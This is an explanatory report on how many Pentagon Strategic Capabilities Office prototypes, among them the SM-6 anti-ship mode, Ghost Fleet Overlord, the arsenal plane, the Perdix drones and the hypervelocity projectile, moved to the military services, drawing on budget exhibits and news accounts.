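# How many of the Pentagon Strategic Capabilities Office's prototypes reached the military services

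## What does the Strategic Capabilities Office do, and when has a project "transitioned"?

The Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO) is a small Pentagon organization that finds new uses for weapons the United States already owns, builds prototypes to prove that they work, and tries to get the Army, Navy, Air Force or Marine Corps to adopt the prototypes. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, founded it in 2012, and Will Roper was its first director.

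The office's purpose is to surprise rivals. Federal News Network's *Recently declassified Pentagon weapons office says rapid prototyping is secret to its success* reports that Roper used a football comparison to explain this to the Senate Appropriations Committee in 2017. He said American forces had run the same playbook for too long, rivals had studied the game film for decades, and the forces now needed trick plays that used the equipment at hand. One project adapted ATACMS, an Army missile for hitting targets on land, to sink ships as well. Another used the kinds of sensors found in smartphones so that a weapon could work out its position after an enemy had jammed GPS. Roper conceded that rivals can buy the same commercial parts, but argued that they cannot combine or operate them as well.

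Two better-known organizations do related work. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) develops new technology, and the Defense Innovation Unit brings in commercial products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth kept that division in a January 9 memorandum, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026). (Department of War is the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department.) He assigned the Strategic Capabilities Office "disruptive applications of existing systems and near-term technologies" and put it under the supervision of the under secretary for research and engineering, the latest decision in a long dispute over who should run the office.

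An unclassified budget document from April 2013, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013), names the office and describes its mission, although the usual account is that the Pentagon kept the office's existence classified until 2016. The deputy secretary declassified the office's charter in September 2016, two months before the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 5105.86* (2016) replaced it. The projects themselves were kept more secret, and the 2013 document leaves their specific uses and plans to a higher classification level.

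### The money

The office says its funding grew from $50 million in 2012 to more than $900 million in 2017. The budget documents don't show the 2012 figure. The office's main budget line, "Advanced Innovative Technologies," starts in fiscal 2014, with zeros for 2012 and 2013. The 2012 money probably came from the services and other defense organizations that worked with the office. Federal News Network described the office's budget as money from those organizations, and in 2012 that money would have appeared in their budget lines.

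That description fits 2017 less well, because by then the office had a second, smaller budget line for early studies. *Advanced Innovative Technologies*, a page from HigherGov, a company that republishes federal budget data, lists the main line at $850.8 million for fiscal 2017. HigherGov's *Advanced Innovative Analysis and Concepts* lists the smaller one at $55.7 million. Together they total about $906 million, enough to account for the office's entire figure.

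The table follows the main line from its first request to the latest one, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Spent or provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 130.0 | 125.8 |
| 2018 | 1,175.8, later raised to 1,482.5 | 1,423.2 |
| 2019 | 1,431.7 | 1,348.0 |
| 2026 | 1,163.5 | 770.8 in regular appropriations, plus 1,002.0 under a separate 2025 law |
| 2027 | 2,626.1 | not yet settled |

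Spending dipped to $732.2 million in fiscal 2021 before it recovered. The two most recent rows reflect a sudden jump. The fiscal 2027 request in the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget, Exhibit R-1* (2026) is nearly twice the previous peak, in 2018. The exhibit gives only a single total for the line, so it doesn't show which projects account for the increase.

Pentagon planners repeatedly expected the office's funding to run out. In 2013 they forecast $102 million for fiscal 2015 and nothing after that. In the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), they forecast $89.4 million for fiscal 2021, about an eighth of what the office ended up spending that year. The forecasts probably covered only projects already under way, each of which had an end date, and left out the new ones that kept being added. This growth is evidence that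 Pentagon leaders and Congress liked paying for prototypes, but it doesn't show whether the services wanted the results. The 2013 document doesn't show that either, since it lists only "TBD" under "Performance Metrics."

### How a project moves through the office

A project begins as a concept study, which the office pays for from the smaller budget line. Analysts look for a new way of fighting and assess whether it is feasible and would matter. They consult the services, the intelligence agencies and the combatant commands (the headquarters that direct American forces in a region such as the Pacific).

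Ideas that survive go before two review teams, one that assesses the technical case and one that assesses the prospects of a handover. Both teams stem from the fiscal 2020 defense authorization act, so projects from Roper's time did not face them in this form. If the teams recommend an idea, engineers compare designs, test individual components and settle the main requirements. This stage, which the Pentagon calls "formulation and risk reduction," is meant to find costly problems before anyone builds the expensive hardware.

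The project then moves to the main budget line, and the office builds a prototype with a partner from the service that might eventually own it. About 25 prototype teams are at work in a typical year. Contender, a project to extend the range of torpedoes, shows the pace. The office moved it out of the study line in fiscal 2017 and planned to design and test subsystems that year. Tests in the water would follow in fiscal 2018, then full-scale trials in a water tunnel and the start of prototype fabrication in fiscal 2019, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018). Those three years came to roughly $195 million.

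The next step is an operational demonstration, a trial of the prototype in realistic military conditions. Roper told the senators that the services "really need to see an operational demonstration before they want to take it." He thought they were wise to insist on one, since a fault missed at this stage could raise the cost of a full program later. The developers usually run the demonstration themselves. An operational test is harder to pass. It is a formal trial in which ordinary military users try the system, and the Pentagon's independent test office oversees it.

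After the demonstration, the service decides whether to fund the project. The office hopes the project will become a program of record, an acquisition program with its own approved line in the service's budget and long-term plan.

### Why a service may decline

That last decision is the weak point of the path because the people who want a new weapon and the people who pay for it are often in different organizations. The office takes many of its problems from the combatant commands, but the services do most of the buying and have their own plans.

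The longer-range torpedo, for example, costs the Navy little while it is a prototype. Once the Navy adopts it, the Navy has to pay for production, spare parts, training and storage, and has to cut or delay something it had already planned. If nobody in the Navy asked for the torpedo, nobody there has a plan that depends on it. The Navy could turn it down even after a flawless demonstration, so a refusal would not prove that the prototype was bad.

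In a 2017 report on prototyping, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defined disruptive projects as ones whose capabilities customers such as the services may not have foreseen. It warned that the Pentagon had set no funding targets for its innovation efforts, which could keep them from becoming established. According to GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), each military organization chooses which technology projects to propose for funding. The under secretary for research and engineering, who now supervises the Strategic Capabilities Office, helps rank the proposals but has no legal authority to certify the services' budgets, and so has limited means of making them fit Pentagon-wide priorities. GAO recommended that Congress consider granting that authority. Moving the office under the under secretary therefore does not by itself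 give it more influence over the services.

Hegseth concedes this in his memorandum, writing that "program offices own the last mile." Program offices are the teams that run individual acquisition programs, mostly inside the services. Hegseth did order one change that could help. Starting with the fiscal 2028 budget, the executives who manage groups of related programs must set aside money for adding new capabilities quickly. A finished prototype could then be funded from that money without first displacing a planned purchase, although the services' own acquisition chiefs will still oversee how the executives spend it.

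### What "transition" means

Official documents use "transition" for several different events, sometimes on neighboring pages. In its 2017 budget exhibit, the Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote that Contender would "transition" in fiscal 2017, meaning that the project would move from the Strategic Capabilities Office's smaller budget line to its larger one. No service took anything over. Elsewhere in the exhibit, the word refers to a handover to the services. It can also describe a weapon already in use. When the Strategic Capabilities Office counted every project it had finished by 2017 as a successful transition, the count depended on which of these events it meant.

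A finer scale is needed, and the Pentagon does not publish one. The six steps below are this text's own yardstick.

| Step | What has happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | The prototype worked in an operational demonstration | An account of the trial and its result |
| Handed over | A service has taken over management of the project | A statement from the service, or a named program office |
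| Funded by the service | The service is spending its own money on it | A matching line in that service's budget |
| Fielded | Operating units have it and can use it | Named units, ships or aircraft |
| Operationally tested | It has been through a formal trial with ordinary users | A result from the independent test office |
| Bought in quantity | The service is buying production numbers, beyond a few prototypes | Purchase quantities in the budget |

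Projects do not always follow this order. A service can field a weapon before its operational test, or fund a project for two years and then cancel it. A single year of service funding is enough for the "funded" step, but a program of record is the firmest form of funding because it comes with a place in the long-term plan.

### A worked example: Assured Tactical C2

Assured Tactical C2 was a project to keep command and control (C2) working when an enemy is trying to disrupt it. According to an exhibit from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, it received $15.1 million in fiscal 2016. The team finished its security assessments and demonstrated the system at Trident Warrior 16, a Navy experiment. The exhibit shows only dashes for fiscal 2017 and 2018, and the description ends with a note that the project "transitions to the Services in FY 2017." The next exhibit, from February 2018, no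 longer lists the project.

A successful handover should look like this in the office's accounts, but so would a cancellation, so the dollar columns alone don't show which projects a service adopted. Funding for several other projects in these exhibits also falls to zero. Advanced Navigation, for example, received $11.7 million in fiscal 2016 and $3.4 million in fiscal 2017, then nothing, and its entry has no note about any service. Funding for Enhanced Munitions stopped after fiscal 2018, with the explanation that the year's money would complete the demonstrations.

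The note on Assured Tactical C2 is weak evidence that the project transitioned. The Pentagon published it in May 2017, more than four months before the fiscal year ended, so it may describe a planned transfer rather than a completed one. It also doesn't name a specific service. On the yardstick, the project counts as demonstrated and, if the Pentagon's account is accurate, handed over. It would count as "funded by the service" only if an Army, Navy, Air Force or Marine Corps budget for fiscal 2017 or later included a line paying for recognizably the same system.

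Finding a project in a service's budget is stronger evidence that it transitioned than failing to find it is that it didn't. A service can fold a prototype into an existing program as an upgrade, under another name, so that outsiders can't match the two. Classification makes the search harder. HigherGov lists eleven projects under the fiscal 2026 request, among them Asgard, Gollum and Rolling Dice, whose goals are secret. For those, the public record gives only a code name, with no description to compare with a service's budget.

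## What did the Navy do with the SM-6 anti-ship missile and the Ghost Fleet Overlord ships?

The SM-6 is a missile that Navy cruisers and destroyers carry to shoot down aircraft and other missiles. In February 2016 Ash Carter, by then secretary of defense, told reporters in San Diego that the Navy was modifying it to hit ships as well. A year earlier, a senior defense official asked about an anti-ship SM-6 had told USNI News, the U.S. Naval Institute's news service, "you will never get anyone to confirm that." The modified missile would reach targets more than 200 nautical miles away at up to three and a half times the speed of sound, according to USNI News. The Harpoon, the anti-ship missile the fleet relied on at the time, dated from the late 1970s and had a much shorter range.

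### Turning an air-defense missile on ships

For most of its flight, an SM-6 takes steering instructions from the launching ship's Aegis combat system, the radar and computers that control the ship's weapons. Near the target, a small radar in the missile's nose, called the seeker, can guide it the rest of the way. The seeker's technology comes from a missile for fighter jets, according to *SM-6*, an entry in the fiscal 2019 annual report of the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

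The SM-6 can attack ships at long range because its seeker has its own radar transmitter, so it can search for a ship that the launching crew can't see. The older SM-2 also had an anti-ship mode, but it homes on the reflection of a radar beam from the launching ship. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so past a few tens of miles the curve of the Earth hides a target ship from the beam.

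The missile still needs information about where to find its target. Against aircraft, the Navy already had a network in which a radar plane, the E-2D Hawkeye, supplies the position of a target beyond the launching ship's view. In 2016 it was unclear whether the network would also work against ships, a question the naval analyst Eric Wertheim raised with USNI News. Raytheon, which makes the missile, said only that the next version, Block IA, "adds a GPS capability." GPS would help a missile reach a distant area of ocean.

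The change was quick and probably cheap, because the missile was already in service and most of the work was in software. The $2.9 billion over five years in Carter's announcement was the price of buying SM-6s, not of modifying them, and the Navy needed the missiles for air defense anyway.

Using the SM-6 against ships has drawbacks. Its warhead is smaller than the Harpoon's, which is in the 500-pound class. Each missile a crew fires at a ship also leaves one fewer for shooting down incoming missiles, and crews can't easily reload the launch cells.

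### Whose project was it?

Accounts of the Strategic Capabilities Office usually list the anti-ship SM-6 among its first successes. The Navy's own account of the first announced firing, the Naval Sea Systems Command's *Navy successfully tests new SM-6 capability* (2016), does not mention the office. The destroyer USS John Paul Jones fired the missile, an earlier Block I version, off Hawaii on January 18, 2016. The target was reportedly the retired frigate Reuben James, which sank.

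Carter promised "a brand-new capability," while NAVSEA described it as a "legacy" capability of Aegis and the SM-2 that the Navy had carried forward into newer equipment. Both were partly right, since the anti-ship mode was old but its range was new. But NAVSEA's description implies that an outside office like the SCO had a smaller role in inventing it.

The Navy ran the work. DOT&E wrote that a Navy project called Future Capabilities Demonstration was adding the new missions "under the overall management of the SM-6 program." Raytheon developed and built the missile with the Navy. The Strategic Capabilities Office may have supplied the idea, the early money or the pressure to finish the job, but the public accounts of the firing and the announcement don't show which. If the office mainly persuaded the Navy to extend something it already had, that was still useful and fits the office's mission,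 but it would be weak evidence that the office can get a service to take on a prototype it had not planned for.

### In the fleet without an operational test

In the fiscal 2019 report, DOT&E wrote that the Navy had added the anti-ship capability "but it has not yet operationally tested that capability." The Navy planned neither an operational test nor a lethality assessment, a study of how much damage a hit would do. DOT&E recommended both and called the new missions significant improvements for cruisers and destroyers. Its staff helped plan and carry out developmental tests, which engineers use to find out whether a design works.

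A year later, the one change was that DOT&E's *Standard Missile (SM)-6*, from the fiscal 2020 report, recommended only the lethality assessment. Lethality is a bigger question for this missile than for a purpose-built anti-ship missile because its warhead is small. The missile's speed would add to the damage, and the frigate reportedly sank. But a retired ship has no crew to fight fires and flooding and no defenses to get past, so one sinking is little evidence of how the missile would perform against a modern warship in combat.

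By fiscal 2024, DOT&E was describing the anti-ship role as an ordinary part of the missile, listing anti-surface warfare in *Standard Missile-6 (SM-6) Family of Missiles* among the capabilities of the current Blocks I and IA. The Navy ran no operational test of any SM-6 that year. Its one firing, from the destroyer USS Preble in March 2024, was at a ballistic missile target, as Seapower's *RTX's SM-6 Intercepts Ballistic Missile Target at Sea* (2024) also reported. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no separate entry for the missile. DOT&E still expects to evaluate the SM-6 on the Navy's three Zumwalt-class destroyers in a later operational test.

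The Army also uses the SM-6. Its truck-towed Typhon launcher fires both SM-6s and Tomahawk cruise missiles. In July 2025, during a live-fire exercise in northern Australia, soldiers used a Typhon to sink a ship target with an SM-6. The exercise was not an operational test.

The Navy was already buying the SM-6, so the anti-ship role didn't have to displace anything else in its plans. The missile is therefore a poor guide to what happens when the office offers a service something new to buy.

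### Ghost Fleet Overlord

In September 2021 the Pentagon released a video of the ship Ranger firing an SM-6 from a container-style launcher on its deck. Ranger was part of Ghost Fleet Overlord, the office's project to convert commercial vessels so they could sail without a crew. Unlike the anti-ship missile, Overlord would require the Navy to buy and operate something it didn't already have.

The office began Overlord in 2018 with support craft from the oil and gas industry, as Defense Daily reported. Starting from existing hulls left the engineers free to concentrate on what a crew normally does:

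- They installed sensors to detect other vessels and software to steer.
- They automated the machinery and made it more reliable, since an unmanned ship has no mechanic aboard to clear a blocked filter or restart a generator in mid-ocean.
- They built communications and controls so that people ashore could supervise the ship and take over.
- They designed the ships to carry modular payloads, such as Ranger's launcher, which the Navy could swap without rebuilding the vessel.

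In February 2018 the Office of the Secretary of Defense planned $206.0 million for "Ghost Fleet" in fiscal 2018 and requested $187.7 million for fiscal 2019. The budget line covers "unmanned maritime vehicles" without naming Overlord, and its details are classified, so some of the $393.7 million may have gone to other craft, though Sea Mob, the office's swarm of small boats, had its own line. The Navy later paid about $40 million apiece for two more Overlord ships. If most of the Ghost Fleet money went to Overlord, it paid mainly for development and testing rather than for the vessels.

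Ranger sailed from the Gulf Coast to the West Coast in October 2020, and a second ship, Nomad, followed in 2021. Nomad covered 4,421 nautical miles, 98 percent of them in autonomous mode, according to the U.S. Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (2021). Both ships went through the Panama Canal in manual mode, which would account for roughly half of the approximately 88 nautical miles that Nomad did not cover autonomously. Sailors from Surface Development Squadron One, a Navy unit that experiments with new kinds of ships, directed Nomad's mission from a center on shore.

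The figure is impressive, but it measures only how the ship steered. It doesn't show whether the ship could operate without people, because a ship in "autonomous mode" can still have people aboard. It also doesn't show how often someone had to repair a machine, or how the ship would have coped if an enemy had jammed its communications.

### The handover

The office handed the two Overlord ships to the Navy at a ceremony in San Diego on March 3, 2022. By then they had traveled 28,982 nautical miles in autonomous mode and taken part in several fleet exercises, according to NAVSEA's *Strategic Capabilities Office transfers Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessels to U.S. Navy* (2022). Jay Dryer, the office's director, said the Navy's program office for unmanned vessels had been a partner from the beginning. The Navy therefore already had people with plans for the technology.

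In fiscal 2020, well before the ceremony, the Navy also used its own money to fund the third and fourth ships, Mariner and Vanguard, at $40 million each, according to Defense Daily. That spending is better evidence of demand than the ceremony.

The two ships the Navy received, however, were test ships. NAVSEA described them as test beds for two planned programs of record, the Medium and the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel, and said they would go on to "follow-on development and fleet experimentation." Whether Overlord would become more than an experiment depended on those programs.

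### What happened to the ships and their successors

The experiments continued in 2023, when Ranger and Mariner crossed the Pacific with two smaller unmanned vessels, Sea Hunter and Seahawk, for a fleet exercise. They carried small crews for at least part of the deployment. The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) includes a photograph of Ranger under way in the Pacific that September. Nomad was reportedly sold in 2024, two years after the Navy took it over, for $2.11 million, about a twentieth of what each of the later ships had cost. The Navy is unlikely to have sold it so soon if it had expected to operate the ship in wartime. The low price doesn't show that the project failed, though, because Nomad was a used commercial hull and its valuable equipment may have been removed before the sale.

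The planned medium and large vessel programs did worse. In July 2025, before the Senate confirmed him as the Navy's top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle told senators that the large vessel was "mission-restricted and unaffordable," The Cipher Brief reported. The same month, the Navy merged the two programs into one, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, which NAVSEA presented as a flexible design for many missions. Congress had worried for years about whether the engines of such ships could survive an ocean crossing and whether their autonomy was mature enough, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Overlord's engineers had worked on both problems, but their results evidently did not end the doubts.

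The merged program lasted less than a year. In April 2026 Rebecca Gassler, who runs the Navy's purchases of robotic systems, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque told a Senate subcommittee that the Navy had canceled it. In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), they said companies' own investment had made the technology mature enough for the Navy to stop funding prototypes and start buying from a competitive "marketplace." Breaking Defense also reported the change in *Navy nixes MASC program, unveils new MUSV 'marketplace' amid Golden Fleet push*.

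Under the new approach, companies bring their own vessels and prove them at sea. The Navy asked for a ship that could carry up to 25 metric tons of payload for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderate waves, The Maritime Executive reported. It chose seven companies from about two dozen. On September 29, 2026, it picked three of the seven, Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic Technologies, to build ten vessels each. The vessels cost an average of $40 million each, and the first are due before the end of fiscal 2027, according to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026). That average price is about what the Navy paid for each of the later Overlord prototypes, without adjusting for inflation.

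Leidos, which built Seahawk, was among the losers (Ceder 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). Seahawk, which was never an Overlord ship, had joined the operational fleet in April and was due to sail with the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt (SOFX, *US Navy Names Seven Contractors for At-Sea MUSV Prototype Testing*). In October an unmanned surface vessel, presumably Seahawk, went to sea with an American carrier strike group for the first time (Shephard, *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*). Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, treated this as the first deployment of a Navy drone boat; by that count, Ranger's months in the Pacific in 2023 were an experiment.

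### A class of ships, or experience?

The Navy built no more than four Overlord ships, and the 30 vessels now on order came from a separate competition, so the Navy did not get a class of ships from Overlord.

The Navy did gain experience from Overlord. Sailors learned to supervise large unmanned ships from shore, and fleet commanders tried them alongside crewed ones. The squadron that controlled Nomad in 2021 has grown into a development group, and the Navy now has separate squadrons for unmanned surface vessels. Gassler and Trinque told the senators about "years of valuable testing with prototypes like the Overlord and Sea Hunter," so the experience came only partly from Overlord.

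It is harder to show that Overlord's software carried over into later programs. At the handover NAVSEA called the advances in autonomy, communications and payloads a "catalyst" for future programs, but the Navy has since canceled the programs NAVSEA had in mind. The vessels the Navy is now buying may use some of Overlord's code, or some of its engineers may have worked on them. But Gassler and Trinque credited industry's investment and did not trace the new vessels' technology to Overlord. The office's spending may have helped create the market the Navy now buys from, though companies had commercial reasons to develop autonomy anyway.

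Overlord may have failed to become a class of ships partly because the Navy kept changing its mind about what it wanted, and a better prototype might not have helped. In the Hudson Institute report *Adapting to Win*, Clark and Patt wrote that the Navy's robotic systems had languished for a decade for lack of focus, and that nearly all of the more than 60 projects under its new robotics executive were still in development. In *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships*, Trevithick (2026) also wrote that the Navy had persistently struggled with larger unmanned fleets.

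On the six-step yardstick, the two projects come out as follows.

| Step | SM-6 anti-ship mode | Ghost Fleet Overlord |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Yes: firing of January 18, 2016 | Yes: long voyages and fleet exercises |
| Handed over | Already under Navy management, so no separate handover needed | Yes: March 3, 2022 |
| Funded by the service | Yes: through the Navy's SM-6 program | Yes, as prototypes: about $40 million each for two more ships |
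| Fielded | Yes: part of the current missile on cruisers and destroyers | No: the ships served as test vessels |
| Operationally tested | No test recorded in DOT&E's entries for fiscal 2019, 2020 or 2024 | No sign of one; DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report has no entry for the ships |
| Bought in quantity | Yes, though the Navy also needed the missiles for air defense | No: the 30 vessels ordered in 2026 came from a separate competition |

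## Why did the arsenal plane, the Perdix drones and the hypervelocity projectile stall?

Like Overlord, the arsenal plane, the Perdix drones and the hypervelocity projectile each needed a service to take on something new. As far as is publicly known, nobody chose an aircraft to become the arsenal plane. Perdix flew well, but public news of it then dwindled. Work on the projectile continued after it left the office's budget, so it only partly stalled.

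### The arsenal plane

Carter announced the arsenal plane on February 2, 2016. He said the office would turn one of the military's oldest aircraft into "a flying launchpad for all sorts of different conventional payloads," Inside Defense reported.

The arsenal plane was meant to address a shortage of weapons at the front. Stealthy fighters such as the F-22 and F-35 can get close to a well-defended enemy, but they carry only a few weapons because they have to keep them inside the fuselage to stay hard to detect. A big old aircraft can carry many more but would be easy to shoot down. Carter proposed that the fighters fly ahead, find targets and send back their locations, while the arsenal plane fired long-range weapons from a safer distance. In The National Interest's *Arsenal Plane*, the analyst Richard Aboulafia traced the idea to a 1980s scheme for large jets that would launch missiles at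 Soviet targets.

The Air Force, which would have had to fly and pay for the arsenal plane, was noncommittal. Lieutenant General Mike Holmes, then its deputy chief of staff for plans and requirements, told reporters that the service would see whether there was "enough there to make it worth investing beyond the concept phase," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He wouldn't say whether the aircraft might be a B-52 or a B-1 bomber, and he wouldn't rule out using it against other aircraft. General Mark Welsh, the chief of staff, could imagine arsenal platforms behind the battle lines, among the fighting or in near space, depending on the purpose and the money, Fighter Sweep reported.

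Alex Grynkewich, who led an Air Force study of air combat in 2030, described two versions of the arsenal plane in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stand-In and Stand-Offish Arsenal Planes*. A large one would stay at the edge of the battle, because it probably couldn't survive modern air defenses. A small one would fly in with F-22s and F-35s and carry extra weapons for them. Grynkewich promised to study both over several years, through prototypes and experiments with the Strategic Capabilities Office. But according to former officials, the Air Force had by then been exploring stealthy unmanned aircraft for the smaller role for more than ten years, so it already had its own candidate.

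Targeting the missiles was probably harder than loading them onto a big aircraft. Grynkewich told FlightGlobal that the arsenal plane would need very good sensors of its own or a reliable cue from another aircraft. A subsonic cruise missile takes about an hour to cover 500 miles. A truck-mounted launcher can drive away in that time, so someone has to keep tracking it and send the missile updates. Roper told reporters that he expected to find a suitable aircraft, but that the office would learn which one did best only once "we start doing the engineering."

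No converted aircraft has appeared in public since, but one budget line may belong to the project. For fiscal 2017, the office requested $198 million for "Alternative Strike," which would launch existing or modified weapons from existing platforms. Inside Defense judged it the only item in the request that came close to Carter's description. The Pentagon refused to discuss it. The Office of the Secretary of Defense planned another $175.8 million for fiscal 2018 and requested $157.4 million for fiscal 2019, bringing the three-year total to about $531 million. By the time of the 2019 request, the team expected to finish the design in 2019 and was buying parts for unspecified "events" in 2020.

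The unclassified documents don't establish whether Alternative Strike was the arsenal plane. Alternative Strike's early plans included wind-tunnel tests and simulations of weapons leaving the launcher. These would suit an aircraft, but also a missile fired from a ship or a truck, and the office often paired one service's weapon with another's launcher. If Alternative Strike was the arsenal plane, the project cost half a billion dollars and got well into design. Otherwise, the arsenal plane has no recognizable budget.

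The Air Force did later fire cruise missiles from large, slow aircraft. In a project called Rapid Dragon, the Air Force Research Laboratory packed missiles into a pallet that slides out of a cargo plane's rear door. Parachutes steady the pallet, and the missiles drop free and start their engines. In December 2021, the crew of an MC-130J, a special operations transport, destroyed a target in the Gulf of Mexico this way. The crew gets its target data from elsewhere, much as in Carter's plan, but the aircraft needs no conversion and can carry freight again the next day.

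Roper is a possible link between the office's arsenal plane and Rapid Dragon. He was the Air Force's acquisition chief by May 2019, when he testified to a House subcommittee (Roper, Holmes and Nahom, 2019), and he could have brought the idea with him. But the Air Force also had its own long history with the idea, and there is no proof that the office's designs or money contributed directly to Rapid Dragon.

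Roper's move also weakens the explanation that the arsenal plane ended because its sponsors left. Carter was gone by early 2017, but Roper had moved to the Air Force, the service that was supposed to adopt the aircraft. An acquisition chief, however, has less say over what the Air Force wants than over how it buys. Holmes, who had doubted in 2016 that the concept was worth more money, was by 2019 the head of Air Combat Command, which runs the fighter force. If the project did end, the most likely reason is that the Air Force never settled on which arsenal plane it wanted, and then found that a pallet of weapons in a cargo plane could do much of the same job.

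### Perdix

Perdix is a drone small enough to fit in a fighter's flare dispenser, which normally ejects burning decoys to distract heat-seeking missiles. Its body is 6.5 inches long and it weighs 290 grams, according to the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology created the original design, and engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory adapted it for military use from 2013, building it entirely from commercial parts. In Defense One's *These Swarming Drones Launch from a Fighter Jet’s Flare Dispensers* (2016), Roper explained that phone makers would keep improving the components at their own expense.

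A canister protects each drone as it leaves the jet, then falls away. The drone starts its computer while dropping, works out which way up it is and makes radio contact with the others. An operator picks a "play," such as surveying a field, rather than steering each drone, and the drones divide the work among themselves. No drone is in charge, so the rest can carry on if one drops out.

In the main trial, on October 26, 2016, three Navy F/A-18s released 103 Perdix drones at China Lake, California. The team removed drones from the swarm and returned them to see whether the others would adjust, and Roper was satisfied that they did. The engineers also programmed a new maneuver within hours and flew it. Eight months later, Roper told Air Force Magazine that more than 90 percent of the drones had survived the release (*Perdix Program Could be DOD’s Pathfinder to Progressive Projects*). Many early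 models had failed to make contact or had stopped working in the cold.

That is good evidence that the swarming software worked, though it all comes from the developers, and weaker evidence that Perdix was a useful weapon. According to the Department of Defense, the jets released the drones at six-tenths of the speed of sound and minus 10 degrees Celsius, while a month earlier Roper had spoken of a drone that could work at minus 40. The published results mention no attempt to jam the radio links that hold the swarm together. The fact sheet lists a little over 20 minutes of flight at 40 to 60 knots, enough for perhaps 13 to 20 nautical miles, so a fighter would have to deliver Perdix almost to the target.

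After the trial, the office worked with what is now the Defense Innovation Unit to find companies that could copy the Lincoln Laboratory design in batches of up to 1,000. It hoped for 1,000 drones in 2017. It is unclear whether any company filled such an order.

The handover was also delayed. In September 2016 Roper told reporters that the question at the end of the next fiscal year would be whether Perdix was "ready for transition to the Air Force" (Defense Daily, *DoD Office Amassing Flight Tests Of Expendable Micro UAV*). The Air Force would first need a reliability figure, which would take many more airdrops. By mid-2017 the Marine Corps, the Navy and special operations forces were also interested, but the services still hadn't decided what they wanted the drone to do.

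The office instead funded a seventh version, Perdix Gen 7, with more endurance, more processing power and a focus on surveillance. It received $1.6 million in fiscal 2017, with $7.0 million planned for 2018 and $10.9 million requested for 2019. The 2017 and 2018 sums match an addition that the Office of the Secretary of Defense made to the office's budget for "emergency warfighting readiness requirements," so someone in the Pentagon may have wanted the drones soon.

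The Gen 7 Perdix drone fell behind schedule. Earlier versions had taken six or seven months each, and Roper expected the Gen 7 design by the end of summer 2017. In February 2018, the schedule still had engineers finishing the design that fiscal year and making the first flights in fiscal 2019. The justification for the 2019 money was a "smooth transition of capability," but planning for a final demonstration would only begin that year. On that schedule, no service could have received a finished Gen 7 before fiscal 2020. It is unclear when the office stopped funding it, and no service budget line has been found that clearly continues the work.

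Competition from another drone is a more likely reason for Perdix's stall than lack of money. All three years of Perdix Gen 7 came to $19.5 million, a tiny sum for the Air Force. The office was also funding Hornet's Nest, a "multi-mission" drone that helicopters, airplanes and ground vehicles could all launch, with a fly-off between competing designs. It planned $24.0 million for Hornet's Nest in 2018 and requested $28.4 million for 2019, together well over twice the Gen 7 total. The drone's size isn't public, but one that didn't have to fit in a flare dispenser could carry more and fly farther.

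Roper also wanted whichever service took over Perdix to buy it in small batches and keep improving the design, as phone makers do, rather than order 100,000 and leave them on a shelf for ten years. That makes sense for a drone built from phone parts, but it is awkward for a service that plans purchases years ahead and has to approve anything its fighters carry as safe. Several services liked Perdix, but apparently none had a program it fitted into.

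### The hypervelocity projectile

The third project, the hypervelocity projectile, aimed to shoot down missiles with guns. Interceptor missiles are expensive and a ship or battery carries a limited number, while guns can fire many cheaper rounds. An ordinary shell can't change course after it leaves the barrel, so it would almost always miss a maneuvering missile. The hypervelocity projectile is a slim guided round that leaves an ordinary gun at about three times the speed of sound. A radar tracks both the projectile and the target, a computer works out the correction, and a radio link sends it to the projectile, which steers with small fins. Engineers call this closing the fire control loop. The projectile's electronics have to survive the shock of being fired from a cannon.

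The hypervelocity projectile project began with a railgun, which accelerates a projectile with a powerful electric current instead of gunpowder. In fiscal 2014, a land-based railgun took up the entire $125.8 million in the office's main budget line. In February 2015, the Office of the Secretary of Defense announced that the project would expand to the Navy's 5-inch deck gun and the Army's 155-millimeter Paladin howitzer. By 2017, the project's budget entry mentioned only powder guns. The new plan suited the office much better because both guns were already in use on ships and in Army units.

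Early results were encouraging. In fiscal 2014 the team tracked eight projectiles in flight with several radars and infrared sensors, and the guidance electronics survived all four launches meant to test them. Later the engineers fired projectiles from several kinds of gun, and Roper told senators in 2017 that manufacturing had moved from government laboratories to industry, Federal News Network reported. The harder tests came later than planned. The 2015 schedule called for live-fire tests against real targets in fiscal 2017, but two years later the team was planning to use simulated targets that year and attempt interceptions in 2018.

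The hypervelocity projectile was by far the most expensive of the three projects with a named budget line. The office budgeted $102.0 million for it in fiscal 2015, $259.7 million in 2016, about $245 million in 2017 and $67.1 million in 2018. With the first year's railgun money, the total is roughly $800 million. The office requested nothing for fiscal 2019, saying the 2018 money would complete the demonstrations.

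Testing continued. In the summer of 2018, the destroyer USS Dewey fired 20 of the projectiles from its standard 5-inch gun during an exercise in the Pacific, USNI News reported the following January. In September 2020, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, an Army howitzer firing the projectile shot down a target drone that stood in for a cruise missile. The test was part of an experiment led by the Air Force, where Roper was still in charge of acquisition. It achieved the project's aim of showing that the sensors, gun and projectile could work together to hit a real target in flight, but one hit on a drone doesn't show that a battery could stop a salvo, let alone a much faster ballistic missile.

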